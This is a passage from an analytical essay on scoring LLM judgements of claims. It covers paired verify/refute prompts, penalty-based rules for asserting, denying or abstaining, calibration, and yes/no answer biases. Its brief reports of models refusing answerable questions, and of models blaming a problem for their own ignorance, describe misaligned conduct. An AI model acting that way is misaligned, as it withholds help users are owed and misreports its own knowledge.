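Rewording the instructions removed most both-verdicts. Allen and colleagues, however, say that these verdicts reflect "genuine LLM inconsistency", meaning that what the model has learned is itself contradictory, and that no rewording of the claim could resolve them. The following percentages are averages of the paper's results for the six models.

| Prompt style | GPQA, both | GPQA, neither | SimpleQA, both | SimpleQA, neither |
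|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11 | 14 | 8 | 29 |
| Zero-shot | 49 | 2 | 44 | 11 |
| Few-shot | 40 | 3 | 31 | 12 |

On each dataset, models given direct prompts more often neither verified nor refuted a claim than did both. The finding that models contradict themselves more often than they profess ignorance therefore depends on the two longer prompt styles.

The verification prompts encourage the model to verify an answer, and the refutation prompts encourage it to refute one. In the longer verification prompts, the stated goal is "not to find fault" but to see whether there is positive evidence. The longer refutation prompts instruct the model to search for counterexamples, construct scenarios in which the answer fails, and "focus on building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". A model following these instructions could therefore argue both for and against the same answer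 without having contradictory knowledge, just as a lawyer could argue both sides of a case.

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o refuted 34 per cent of the proposed answers with the direct prompts and 90 per cent of the same answers with the zero-shot prompts. Only half of the answers were wrong, so with the zero-shot prompts it must have refuted at least 79 per cent of the right ones. GPT-4o Mini refuted 97.5 per cent of the answers on GPQA with the zero-shot prompts, and when a model refutes nearly every answer, its refutations are little evidence that any particular answer is wrong.

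The longer prompts also made some models reason more, which might have led them to find real conflicts. Llama 4 Maverick's results on GPQA suggest that this was not the main cause. It already wrote long responses to the direct prompts, using about 6,200 tokens per item, and gave both-verdicts on 4 per cent of items. With the zero-shot prompts, both-verdicts rose to 37 per cent, while the total rose to about 7,500 tokens, and the longer instructions accounted for nearly all of that increase. The few-shot prompts repeat the one-sided instructions but include an example in which refutation fails because the proposed answer, that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon, is correct. Both-verdicts were less common with these prompts than with the zero-shot ones.

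Other research finds that the wording of a question affects a model's verdict. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. Each question names either the correct answer or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms, while the evidence stays the same. The models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact depending on which answer the question named. Verification and refutation prompts instead keep the named answer the same and change whether the model is asked to verify or refute it.

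The prompts also complicate the contrast between model families. Allen and colleagues compare the families using zero-shot prompts on SimpleQA, where GPT models gave far more both-verdicts than Claude models. They interpret the Claude models' results as a sign of greater caution and call such patterns "epistemic signatures". The table shows these results alongside the zero-shot results for GPQA, in per cent.

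| Family | SimpleQA, both | SimpleQA, neither | GPQA, both | GPQA, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59.0 | 0.1 | 52.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude | 19.6 | 30.4 | 48.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama | 52.9 | 2.7 | 44.8 | 1.4 |

The contrast almost disappears on GPQA, so the Claude models don't generally withhold judgement more than the GPT models. They gave more neither-verdicts on SimpleQA in every prompt style, though, so there may be a stable difference in how the two families deal with obscure facts. The Claude models also differed from each other. In the zero-shot style, Haiku gave neither-verdicts on 47 per cent of the SimpleQA items and Sonnet on 14 per cent, so an average of the two doesn't describe either model well.

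The paper's comparison of topics is even less reliable, because the published proportions imply that the sample had only 11 items about video games and 14 about history. Both-verdicts were most common for video games, at 64 per cent, and least common for history, at 36 per cent. Allen and colleagues suggest this may be because history is better documented.

All six models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a replication with newer ones. In the closest later test, Nakshbandi and colleagues had small open models judge a sentence about a mixed group and its negation. Llama 3.1 never judged both sentences true without special help, and a DeepSeek model did so in at most 4 per cent of scenarios with any prompt. The prompts supplied all the facts and did not ask the models to argue for either side. Low rates would therefore be expected if models endorse both a claim and its negation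 mainly because of one-sided instructions, but also if they contradict themselves only when relying on memory.

### What a neither-verdict means

Neither-verdicts look more like real ignorance. In every prompt style they were more common on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts that a model has either learned or not, than on GPQA, where it can work towards an answer. But a scorer who sees only the last line cannot tell whether "cannot verify" means that the model has no information about the claim, doubts the claim, or has no means of looking anything up.

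In Allen and colleagues' examples, the reasons a model can neither verify nor refute a claim vary. They expect this result for the claim that "compound7" is addictive, because the name is new to the model. They also report it for the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is contested because low doses protect some patients and cause bleeding in others. Their main illustration is the claim that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, where they call the result incompleteness in the model's knowledge. But the reason was that views differ on who discovered America, and the model evidently had information about those views. More facts about 1492 would not help, because it is unclear what counts as a discovery.

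The experiment could not show whether the method recognises truth-value gaps, because every proposed answer was either right or wrong. The prompts suggest it would often miss them. The zero-shot prompt lists "category mistakes" among the grounds for refutation. If X is a pen name, a model following that prompt could reasonably reply that a pen name has no year of birth and end with "REFUTED". The pair would be ⟨f, t⟩, the same as for a real person born in 1934. The scoring would then treat a weak rejection as a strong denial.

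Asking about the negation too would reveal the difference, as it would with a "no" to a plain question. A model that treats the pen-name claim as having a truth-value gap should refute both the claim and its negation, while a model that lacks the relevant information should neither verify nor refute either one. This takes four prompts per claim instead of two, and it would work only if the refutation prompt did not lead models to refute nearly everything.

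Allen and colleagues tested how models judge answers that somebody else proposed, not how they answer questions themselves. A model might answer "1931" to an open question without hedging and then, as a judge, fail to verify that answer. The experiment also gives no evidence about how the method would grade an abstention, because none of the 800 proposed answers was "I don't know". An evaluator could adapt the method by putting each model's own answers through the two prompts. This would show whether the model's judgments support its own assertions, but the evaluator would still need a separate rule for scoring abstentions.

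### Whether the result supports bilateralism

Allen and colleagues also write that their work "empirically validates Rumfitt's philosophical position", because treating assertion and denial as two basic acts "provides superior analytical power". Even if the baseline had abstained equally often, the higher macro-F1 would only weakly support this claim, because the experiment does not compare the two philosophical positions.

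Rumfitt's + and − are answers to a single question, almost exactly like TRUE and FALSE in the baseline. The baseline's longer prompts also told the models to look for evidence on both sides. Frege and Rumfitt would interpret FALSE differently, but either could use the baseline. Asking separately to verify and to refute adds a second question, so that "no" to both can be recorded.

The logic that Allen and colleagues use differs from Rumfitt's too. It allows a both-verdict as a legitimate value, whereas under Rumfitt's principle of Non-Contradiction such a verdict would be a mistake that the speaker has to correct. It also rejects excluded middle, which holds in Rumfitt's system. Simonelli's system without the coordination principles is philosophically closer to it.

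In the letter that called low coverage a feature, Allen and colleagues say they treat language models as aggregators of linguistic patterns and do not require them to have beliefs, understanding or intentions. This assumption is sensible for a tool that collects verdicts, but it makes the appeal to Rumfitt harder to defend. His theory is about what speakers do when they answer "yes" or "no", and a system could produce useful verdicts without doing what speakers do.

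A more relevant experiment would compare two pairs of prompts. The first pair would ask the model to verify that X was born in 1931 and to refute the same claim. The second would replace the request for a refutation with a request to verify that X was *not* born in 1931. A follower of Frege could use the second pair without recognising denial as a basic act. If the first pair produced better verdicts at the same coverage, with equally neutral instructions, then asking for a refutation would elicit information that asking about the negation does not. If the pairs did equally well, the benefit would come from asking twice.

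## Scoring assertion, denial and abstention

A benchmark needs a rule for how many points a verdict earns, whether the evaluator asks for it once or twice. One way to set the rule is to start from how serious a mistake would be and work out when a model should assert a claim, deny it or abstain.

### When a verdict pays

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0. Suppose also that every claim is either true or false, so that "no" is a strong denial. If a model gives a claim the probability p of being true, its expected scores are

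- p − (1 − p)L for asserting the claim,
- (1 − p) − pL for denying it,
- 0 for abstaining.

Asserting beats abstaining when p is above the threshold t = L/(1+L), and denying beats abstaining when p is below 1 − t = 1/(1+L). C. K. Chow published a similar rule for recognition systems in 1970.

| Penalty L | Assert if p is above | Deny if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
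| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With L = 3, a model that gives the claim about 1931 a probability of 0.6 should abstain, because asserting it would score −0.6 on average and denying it would score −1.4.

With L = 1, abstaining never has a higher expected score than the better of asserting and denying. The expected score is 2p − 1 for asserting and 1 − 2p for denying, so the better verdict scores |2p − 1| on average, which is zero only if p is exactly 0.5. With a penalty below 1, even choosing a verdict by coin toss has a positive expected score.

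The same penalty does reward abstaining on open questions. Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 40 per cent and every other year less. If asked "When was X born?", it should abstain, because answering "1931" has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If asked whether X was born in 1931, it can answer "no", which has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model has the same information in both cases, but the second question lets it score a point for ruling out a single year.

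If exactly one of a multiple-choice question's n options is right, the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/n, so abstaining can have a higher expected score than answering only if L is greater than 1/(n − 1). This threshold is 1 for two options, 1/3 for four, and close to zero for an open question with thousands of possible answers. The Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, therefore discourages guessing on the open questions for which Artificial Analysis designed it, but would not on a true-or-false test.

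The two kinds of error need not carry the same penalty. If the claim is "This mushroom is safe to eat", a false "yes" might lose 99 points and a false "no" only 1. A model should then assert the claim if its probability of being true is above 0.99, deny it if the probability is below 0.5, and abstain in between. The penalty depends on the mistake about the mushroom, so wrongly asserting "This mushroom is not safe" should also lose 1 point. With unequal penalties, the scorer must therefore track how the question is worded, but it does not have to treat denial as a separate act.

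### Payoffs for claims that may lack a truth value

Truth-value gaps affect the choice of act, because a weak rejection is correct for claims that are neither true nor false as well as for false ones. Suppose a model rates X as probably a pen name, and assigns the claim about 1931 a probability of 0.1 of being true, 0.3 of being false and 0.6 of being neither. With L = 3, the expected scores are as follows.

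| Act | Chance of being correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 |
| Strong denial | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 |
| Weak rejection | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Abstention | – | 0 |

Adding the verdict "neither" would not help this model. That answer would be correct with a probability of 0.6, so its expected score would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model is 90 per cent confident that the claim is not true, but not confident enough to call it either false or gappy. On a benchmark with the options "true", "false", "neither" and "I don't know", it should abstain, so the benchmark would not record that confidence, which only a weak rejection can express.

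However, these payoffs have the flaw that a weak rejection never scores less than a strong denial, because it is correct whenever the denial is. A model could reply "We can't say that" to every claim it doubts and never call anything false. The obvious fix is to give fewer points for a correct weak rejection, since it is less informative. If it scored only half a point, a weak rejection would still beat abstaining in the pen-name case, scoring 0.15 points. But for a claim that is false with a probability of 0.95 and otherwise true, a strong denial would score 0.80 and a weak rejection about 0.33.

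### The values behind the numbers

How much lower to set the score is a value judgement, and the other scores involve several more. A false "yes" is scored as badly as a false "no", and strongly denying a gappy claim scores no better than denying a true one. A correct "no" scores as much as a correct "yes", although the "yes" gives the questioner X's year of birth. Abstaining carries no penalty, even if the model had the answer. Logic can determine which acts are correct for a claim of a given status and which acts clash, but people who agree on that can still disagree about every one of these scores.

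The right penalty also varies from question to question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts inventing the meaning of an acronym with making a mistake about how much a lift can carry. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to quantify such differences in *UtilityBench*, a benchmark of 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have answers. The other half come from AbstentionBench and call for a refusal, a request for details or a correction. From groups of four questions, language models picked the ones on which a failure would do the most and the least harm. The researchers turned these choices into a penalty for each question. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with a ranking by 25 people. Such comparisons can order mistakes by seriousness, but they can't establish how many right answers a mistake outweighs,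 so the researchers also had to choose a scale.

Lei and colleagues also deduct points for unnecessary refusals, because a user who gets no answer has to look for help elsewhere. If refusing an answerable question loses C points, answering scores at least as well on average when p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and their usual C = 2, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.25. With these values, a model would have no reason to abstain on a true-or-false test, since the better verdict loses at most 1 point on average and abstaining would lose 2. Abstaining can score better on such a test only if C is less than (L − 1)/2.

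The ranking of the 20 models tested changed little for values of C between 0.5 and 4. It changed substantially at values of about 16 and above, in favour of models that attempt more questions. How annoying an evaluator finds an unnecessary "I don't know" can therefore determine which model ranks higher.

### Open rubrics

A model can't apply a threshold it hasn't been given, so *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* recommends open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. The rule can either deduct L points for a wrong answer and give 0 for an abstention, or give 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. The two forms are equivalent, because subtracting t from every score in the second and dividing by 1 − t gives the first. A penalty of 3 corresponds to 75 per cent credit for abstaining, and the researchers consider the credit easier to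 understand.

They tried this in February 2026 with the SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. They also wanted to know whether the scoring rule would favour a simple technique for reducing false answers, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the technique and then with it.

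| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The technique raised every score when there was a stated rule, but without one it lowered the accuracy (L = 0) of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

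The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because it came from a different technique. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. At L = 1, the original technique helped whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to favour it. Stating the rule also raised scores without the technique, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, presumably because the models made fewer unwise guesses.

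At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the technique, even though they generally abstained more as the threshold rose. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows open rubrics perfectly might still misjudge how much a mistake matters to a user who hasn't stated one.

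### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In other experiments, models responded even less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 99 per cent confident. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time, and their error rates hardly changed as the penalty varied.

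Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similarly flat pattern. They then tested whether the models would have scored better by following their stated confidence, keeping only the answers whose stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' stated confidence contains useful information about their uncertainty, but that their decisions don't reflect it. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91 per cent, though it got few questions right. The models therefore failed to abstain partly because they underestimated how often they were wrong.

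Confidence affects whether models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave each SimpleQA question four answer options and measured GPT-4o's confidence in its choices. When they then added a fifth option for abstaining, GPT-4o chose it 57 per cent of the time, mostly where its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 per cent, although nobody had given it a threshold. They also altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Its abstention rate fell to 7 per cent when they made it more confident and rose to 67 per cent when they made it less confident.

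GPT-4o abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues stated a higher confidence threshold for answering, but it didn't follow the threshold closely. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, it abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent. It should never have abstained at that threshold, because the most likely of four options always has at least a 25 per cent chance of being right. The prompt may partly explain the extra abstentions, because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds better than not answering.

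*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with stated points for right and wrong answers, such as 1 and −8, or 8 and −1. Leading models refused to answer more often as the penalty grew, but did not maximise their scores. They made better choices when the experimenters split the task into separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

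The way a prompt offers abstention can affect how often models abstain more than the stated stakes do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the threshold. When the line was absent, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which no model with stable probabilities should do. One model did this on 40 per cent of the questions.

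Rewards for abstaining seem to influence models more than penalties for errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini that it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was the better choice only if it was more than 70 per cent likely to be right. They then required a best guess on every question it had declined, to find out which ones it would have got wrong. Of all the questions it got wrong, including these guesses, it had abstained on 48 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 barely changed this figure (47 per cent), while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased it to 78 per cent. With that reward, abstaining always scored more than answering, but GPT-5 mini still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right.

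The experiment closest to judging claims used logic problems in which a conclusion is either true or false given some premises. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as a third option, although it was never the correct answer. The average accuracy of three models fell from 79 to 59 per cent, and 35 per cent of their answers were "Unknown". A meaningless third option, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

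Ling and colleagues regard these abstentions as a bias, because the models got about 66 per cent of the same problems right when they had to answer. Whether abstaining was a mistake depends on the penalty for errors. The models made errors on about 21 per cent of the problems without the extra option and 6 per cent with it. At L = 1, the option lowers the average score slightly, from 0.59 to 0.54, but at L = 3 it raises it from 0.18 to 0.42. The option raises the average score once the penalty for an error exceeds about 1.4 points. Whatever the penalty, the models' explanations were mistaken. When the researchers asked whether the problem or the model was at fault, the models blamed the problem at least 95 per cent of the time, so they presented their own ignorance as a fact about the claim.

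Training can change how cautious a model is. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a small model on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error. As L rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent of the total and abstentions rose from almost none to 34 per cent. But each version suits one penalty, and a single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a similar experiment, in which a model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more.

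Telling somewhat newer models that they may refuse also works better than telling them to consider the risk. Lei and colleagues found that a hint about refusing made all four models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna, more cautious, but an instruction to consider the risk of each question first had inconsistent effects. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

### One number or two

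All these rules assume that one number can represent a model's information about a claim. If p is the probability of a claim, 1 − p is the probability of its negation, so confidence in an assertion determines confidence in its denial. A single number hides the difference between having evidence that the odds are even and having no evidence either way. A model should give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a fair coin will land heads. If it has no information about X, it might also give 0.5 to the claim that X was born in the first half of the year.

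One could instead record the support for A and the support for ¬A separately, and require only that they add up to at most 1. The coin would get 0.5 and 0.5, and the claim about X would get 0 and 0. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory of this kind, in which "belief functions" measure how much the evidence supports each side. If the two numbers add up to less than 1, the remainder is uncommitted, and further evidence could move it to either side.

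Hartry Field uses similar pairs for a different purpose. On his account, a person accepts a claim when their degree of belief in it is above some threshold, and rejects it when their degree of belief is below 1 minus that threshold. If the degrees of belief in A and ¬A can add up to less than 1, a person can reject both. Field wants to allow this for the liar sentence, where someone might have a degree of belief of 0 in both the sentence and its negation.

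The same pair therefore stands for complete ignorance in one theory and for confident rejection of both sides in the other. This affects scoring because the two numbers alone do not distinguish a truth-value gap from ignorance. Suppose the support is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for ¬A, with L = 3. If the missing 0.6 means that the claim probably has no truth value, weak rejection earns 0.6 points on average, as in the pen-name case. If it means that evidence is missing, the claim might be true with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Saying "no" could then earn anything from 0.6 to −1.8 points on average, so a cautious model would abstain.

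Many Bayesians object to such pairs because they seem to lead to bad bets. Suppose somebody's degrees of belief in A and ¬A are 0.3 and 0.2, and these are the prices at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from them for 0.5 and is certain to collect 1. Defenders of belief functions reply that the numbers are only buying prices, and that this person would not sell a ticket on A for less than 0.8. Field replies instead that if A is like the liar sentence, perhaps neither ticket will ever pay, so the bookmaker's profit isn't certain.

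A Bayesian can also explain the difference between the coin and X without a second number, as a difference in what Keynes called the weight of the evidence. A coin known to be fair still has a 0.5 chance of heads after it has landed heads once. If nothing is known about the coin's bias, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3 after one head. This difference in weight has no effect on a single decision with fixed payoffs. When p is 0.5 and L is 3, either verdict loses 1 point on average, so the model should abstain about both the coin and X. The difference becomes useful if the model can look something up, because a biography could settle when X was born but nothing in a library would help with the coin.

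Bayesians can handle gaps too, by treating "true", "false" and "neither" as three possibilities whose probabilities add up to 1. Field can't do this for the liar sentence, because on his theory nobody should assert that it is neither true nor false. Few benchmark claims have this problem, so three ordinary probabilities seem a better basis for scoring than two unusual ones.

When asked whether a statement is true, a language model gives one probability to replying "True" and another to replying "False", and the two can add up to less than 1 because the model might say something else. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, used 48,680 statements in eight languages to compare the probability of "True" alone with its share of the two probabilities combined. The probability alone ranked a true statement above a false one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 69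 per cent for the share, which was also better calibrated. The probability of "False" thus adds information that the probability of "True" lacks. The remaining probability is a poor measure of ignorance, however, since some of it may belong to words such as "Yes".

### Calibration and coverage

A threshold works as intended only if the probabilities it applies to are calibrated. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. An evaluator groups replies by stated confidence, finds the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Abstentions complicate this because they contain no answer to check.

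Measuring calibration only on answered items can hide a model's underconfidence on the items it declines. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 claims with 80 per cent confidence and gets 48 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those claims. It abstains on the other 40 because its confidence is 50 per cent, but it would have got 32 of them right. Across all 100 claims, its calibration error is 12 percentage points.

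Zong and colleagues' experiments included forced guesses, so calibration error can be measured both on the questions a model answered and on all questions. On a set of questions about obscure facts, using their full prompt, GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 0.15 on the questions it answered and 0.10 on all of them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was 0.31 and 0.33. Leaving out abstentions therefore made GPT-5 mini look worse calibrated and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite look slightly better. The guesses also show whether a model abstains on the right questions. GPT-5 mini declined 64 per cent of the questions it would have got wrong and 19 per cent of those it would have got right.

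Risk–coverage curves show the effect of every possible threshold. The evaluator ranks a model's answers by confidence and adds them step by step, starting with the most confident. Each step increases coverage, and the curve plots risk, the share of the included answers that are wrong, against coverage. If a model's confidence is informative, risk rises with coverage. The curve uses confidence only to rank the answers, so the confidence does not need to be calibrated.

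The payoffs determine which point on the curve is best. With accuracy as the share of given answers that are right, the average score per question is

coverage × (1 + L) × (accuracy − t).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same formula without the factor 1 + L, which does not change the ranking at a fixed threshold. A model that always abstains scores 0, and its risk is undefined because it gives no answers. The table compares two invented points on one model's curve.

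| Coverage | Accuracy | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Answering more questions is better at L = 1, and answering fewer is better at L = 3 and L = 9. Allen and colleagues' two prompts produced only one point for each group of models. A curve for the one-prompt baseline would have allowed a fairer comparison.

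*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tests 11 models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA at several confidence thresholds. Each model listed the information it needed for a question, rated its confidence in each item and answered only if the average rating was above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6 per cent of the questions and got 89.7 per cent of those right. When they reasoned step by step and had to answer every question, they got 86.9 per cent right. Per 100 questions, the method gave up about eight right answers to avoid about four wrong ones, so it raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about twice the credit for a right one. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 increased the share of questions answered by less than one percentage point, which suggests that most of the models' ratings were too high for the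 threshold to have much effect.

Claim judgements may need separate curves for "yes" and "no". Suppose a model judges 100 claims, half of them true. It asserts 40, 30 of them correctly, denies 40, 38 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 20. Its overall accuracy on the claims it answers is 85 per cent, above the 75 per cent threshold for L = 3. But the denials scored 32 points and the assertions scored zero, because ten errors at 3 points each cancelled out 30 correct answers. Separate curves would show this difference and suggest a stricter threshold for "yes" alone.

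## Whether a model's yes and no are the same kind of act

Using a stricter threshold for "yes" than for "no" makes sense only if both words express judgements about the claim. A person's "no" usually does, but a language model might answer "no" because of a general bias towards that word or because of the question's wording. Its answer would then carry no information about the claim, and it would be a mistake to score it as a denial.

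### Preferences for a word

People tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The models answered questions about legal texts, each with two possible answers, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Every question came in five wordings:

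- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the options "Valid" and "Void"
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negative agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, replacing the neutral wording with the yes/no wording raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the disagreement question more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral one. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In Polish, for example, the yes/no wording lowered the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 29 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and raised it by 536 per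 cent for Gemma 2.

If a model favoured the word "no", its "no" would be poor evidence of denial. For example, a model might answer "no" to 80 per cent of questions whatever they are about. On 100 claims, half of them false, it would get credit for about 40 correct denials. If the benchmark asked "Is it false that ...?" instead, the same habit would make the model endorse about 80 of the claims.

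However, Braun's counts do not clearly show a preference for the word "no". Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so these answers should be compared with the model's "valid" answers under the neutral wording. A preference for "no" should have made the "no" answers more numerous, but all five models gave 31 to 85 per cent fewer of them.

The agreement and disagreement questions differ by one word, which allows a more direct test. For each of the 3,394 English items, a consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so its "yes" answers would total 3,394.

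| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total | Difference from 3,394 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 | +889 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 | +682 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 | +952 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 | +1,020 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 | −59 |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often, and in at least 1,020 cases Llama 3.3 70B must have both agreed and disagreed with the same statement. All five models chose the first option, such as "valid", most often with the neutral wording. That wording always listed the option first, which may have made the models more likely to choose it. Braun tested only one prompt for each wording, so the study cannot show whether the order caused this, but it does show that a small change of wording can reverse many answers.

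*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", and that this persists in current models. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a mild preference for "no" on plain questions in all 48 combinations of model and language, but the preference reversed in 19 of them when the questions were negative.

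*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the preference for "no" was strongest when a model lacked the relevant knowledge. Offering "I don't know" as an option reduced the preference, while step-by-step reasoning increased it. Some "no" answers on a yes-or-no benchmark may therefore come from models that would have abstained if the format had allowed it.

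Counting a model's "yes" and "no" answers cannot show why it favors one of them. In most yes-or-no questions, a model might favor "yes" because of the word itself, because it is listed first, or because it affirms what the question proposes. To separate these factors, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten leading models about 20 moral dilemmas, more than 1.3 million times in all. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Some listed "yes" first, and others listed "no" first. Another set replaced both words with letters and varied what each letter meant.

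The results run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the usual comparison of opposite questions, a very strong bias towards "no". The word itself accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 without reasoning and would have passed the usual test. But when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. In the ordinary format, an opposite bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this.

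These biases were largest on dilemmas where a model's numerical ratings showed no firm view, and nearly disappeared where the ratings showed a firm one. A "no" is therefore least trustworthy where a model might do better to abstain. Longer reasoning reduced some of the biases, but GPT-5.6 Luna still had a bias of +0.22 towards affirming at the highest reasoning setting tested. Letting the models state a decision in their own words worked better. Judge models from two companies agreed on how to classify 99.3 per cent of these statements, and the decisions fitted the models' numerical ratings well. The experiment concerned moral views, so it does not show how large these biases are for factual claims.

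### Signals inside the model

Since wording can distort an answer, researchers have also tried to tell from a model's internal activations whether it classes a statement as true or false. A linear probe finds a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Early probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", often failed on statements containing "not". In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this failure by identifying two directions, one that separates true statements from false ones in general and another that points towards truth for affirmative statements but towards falsehood for negated ones.

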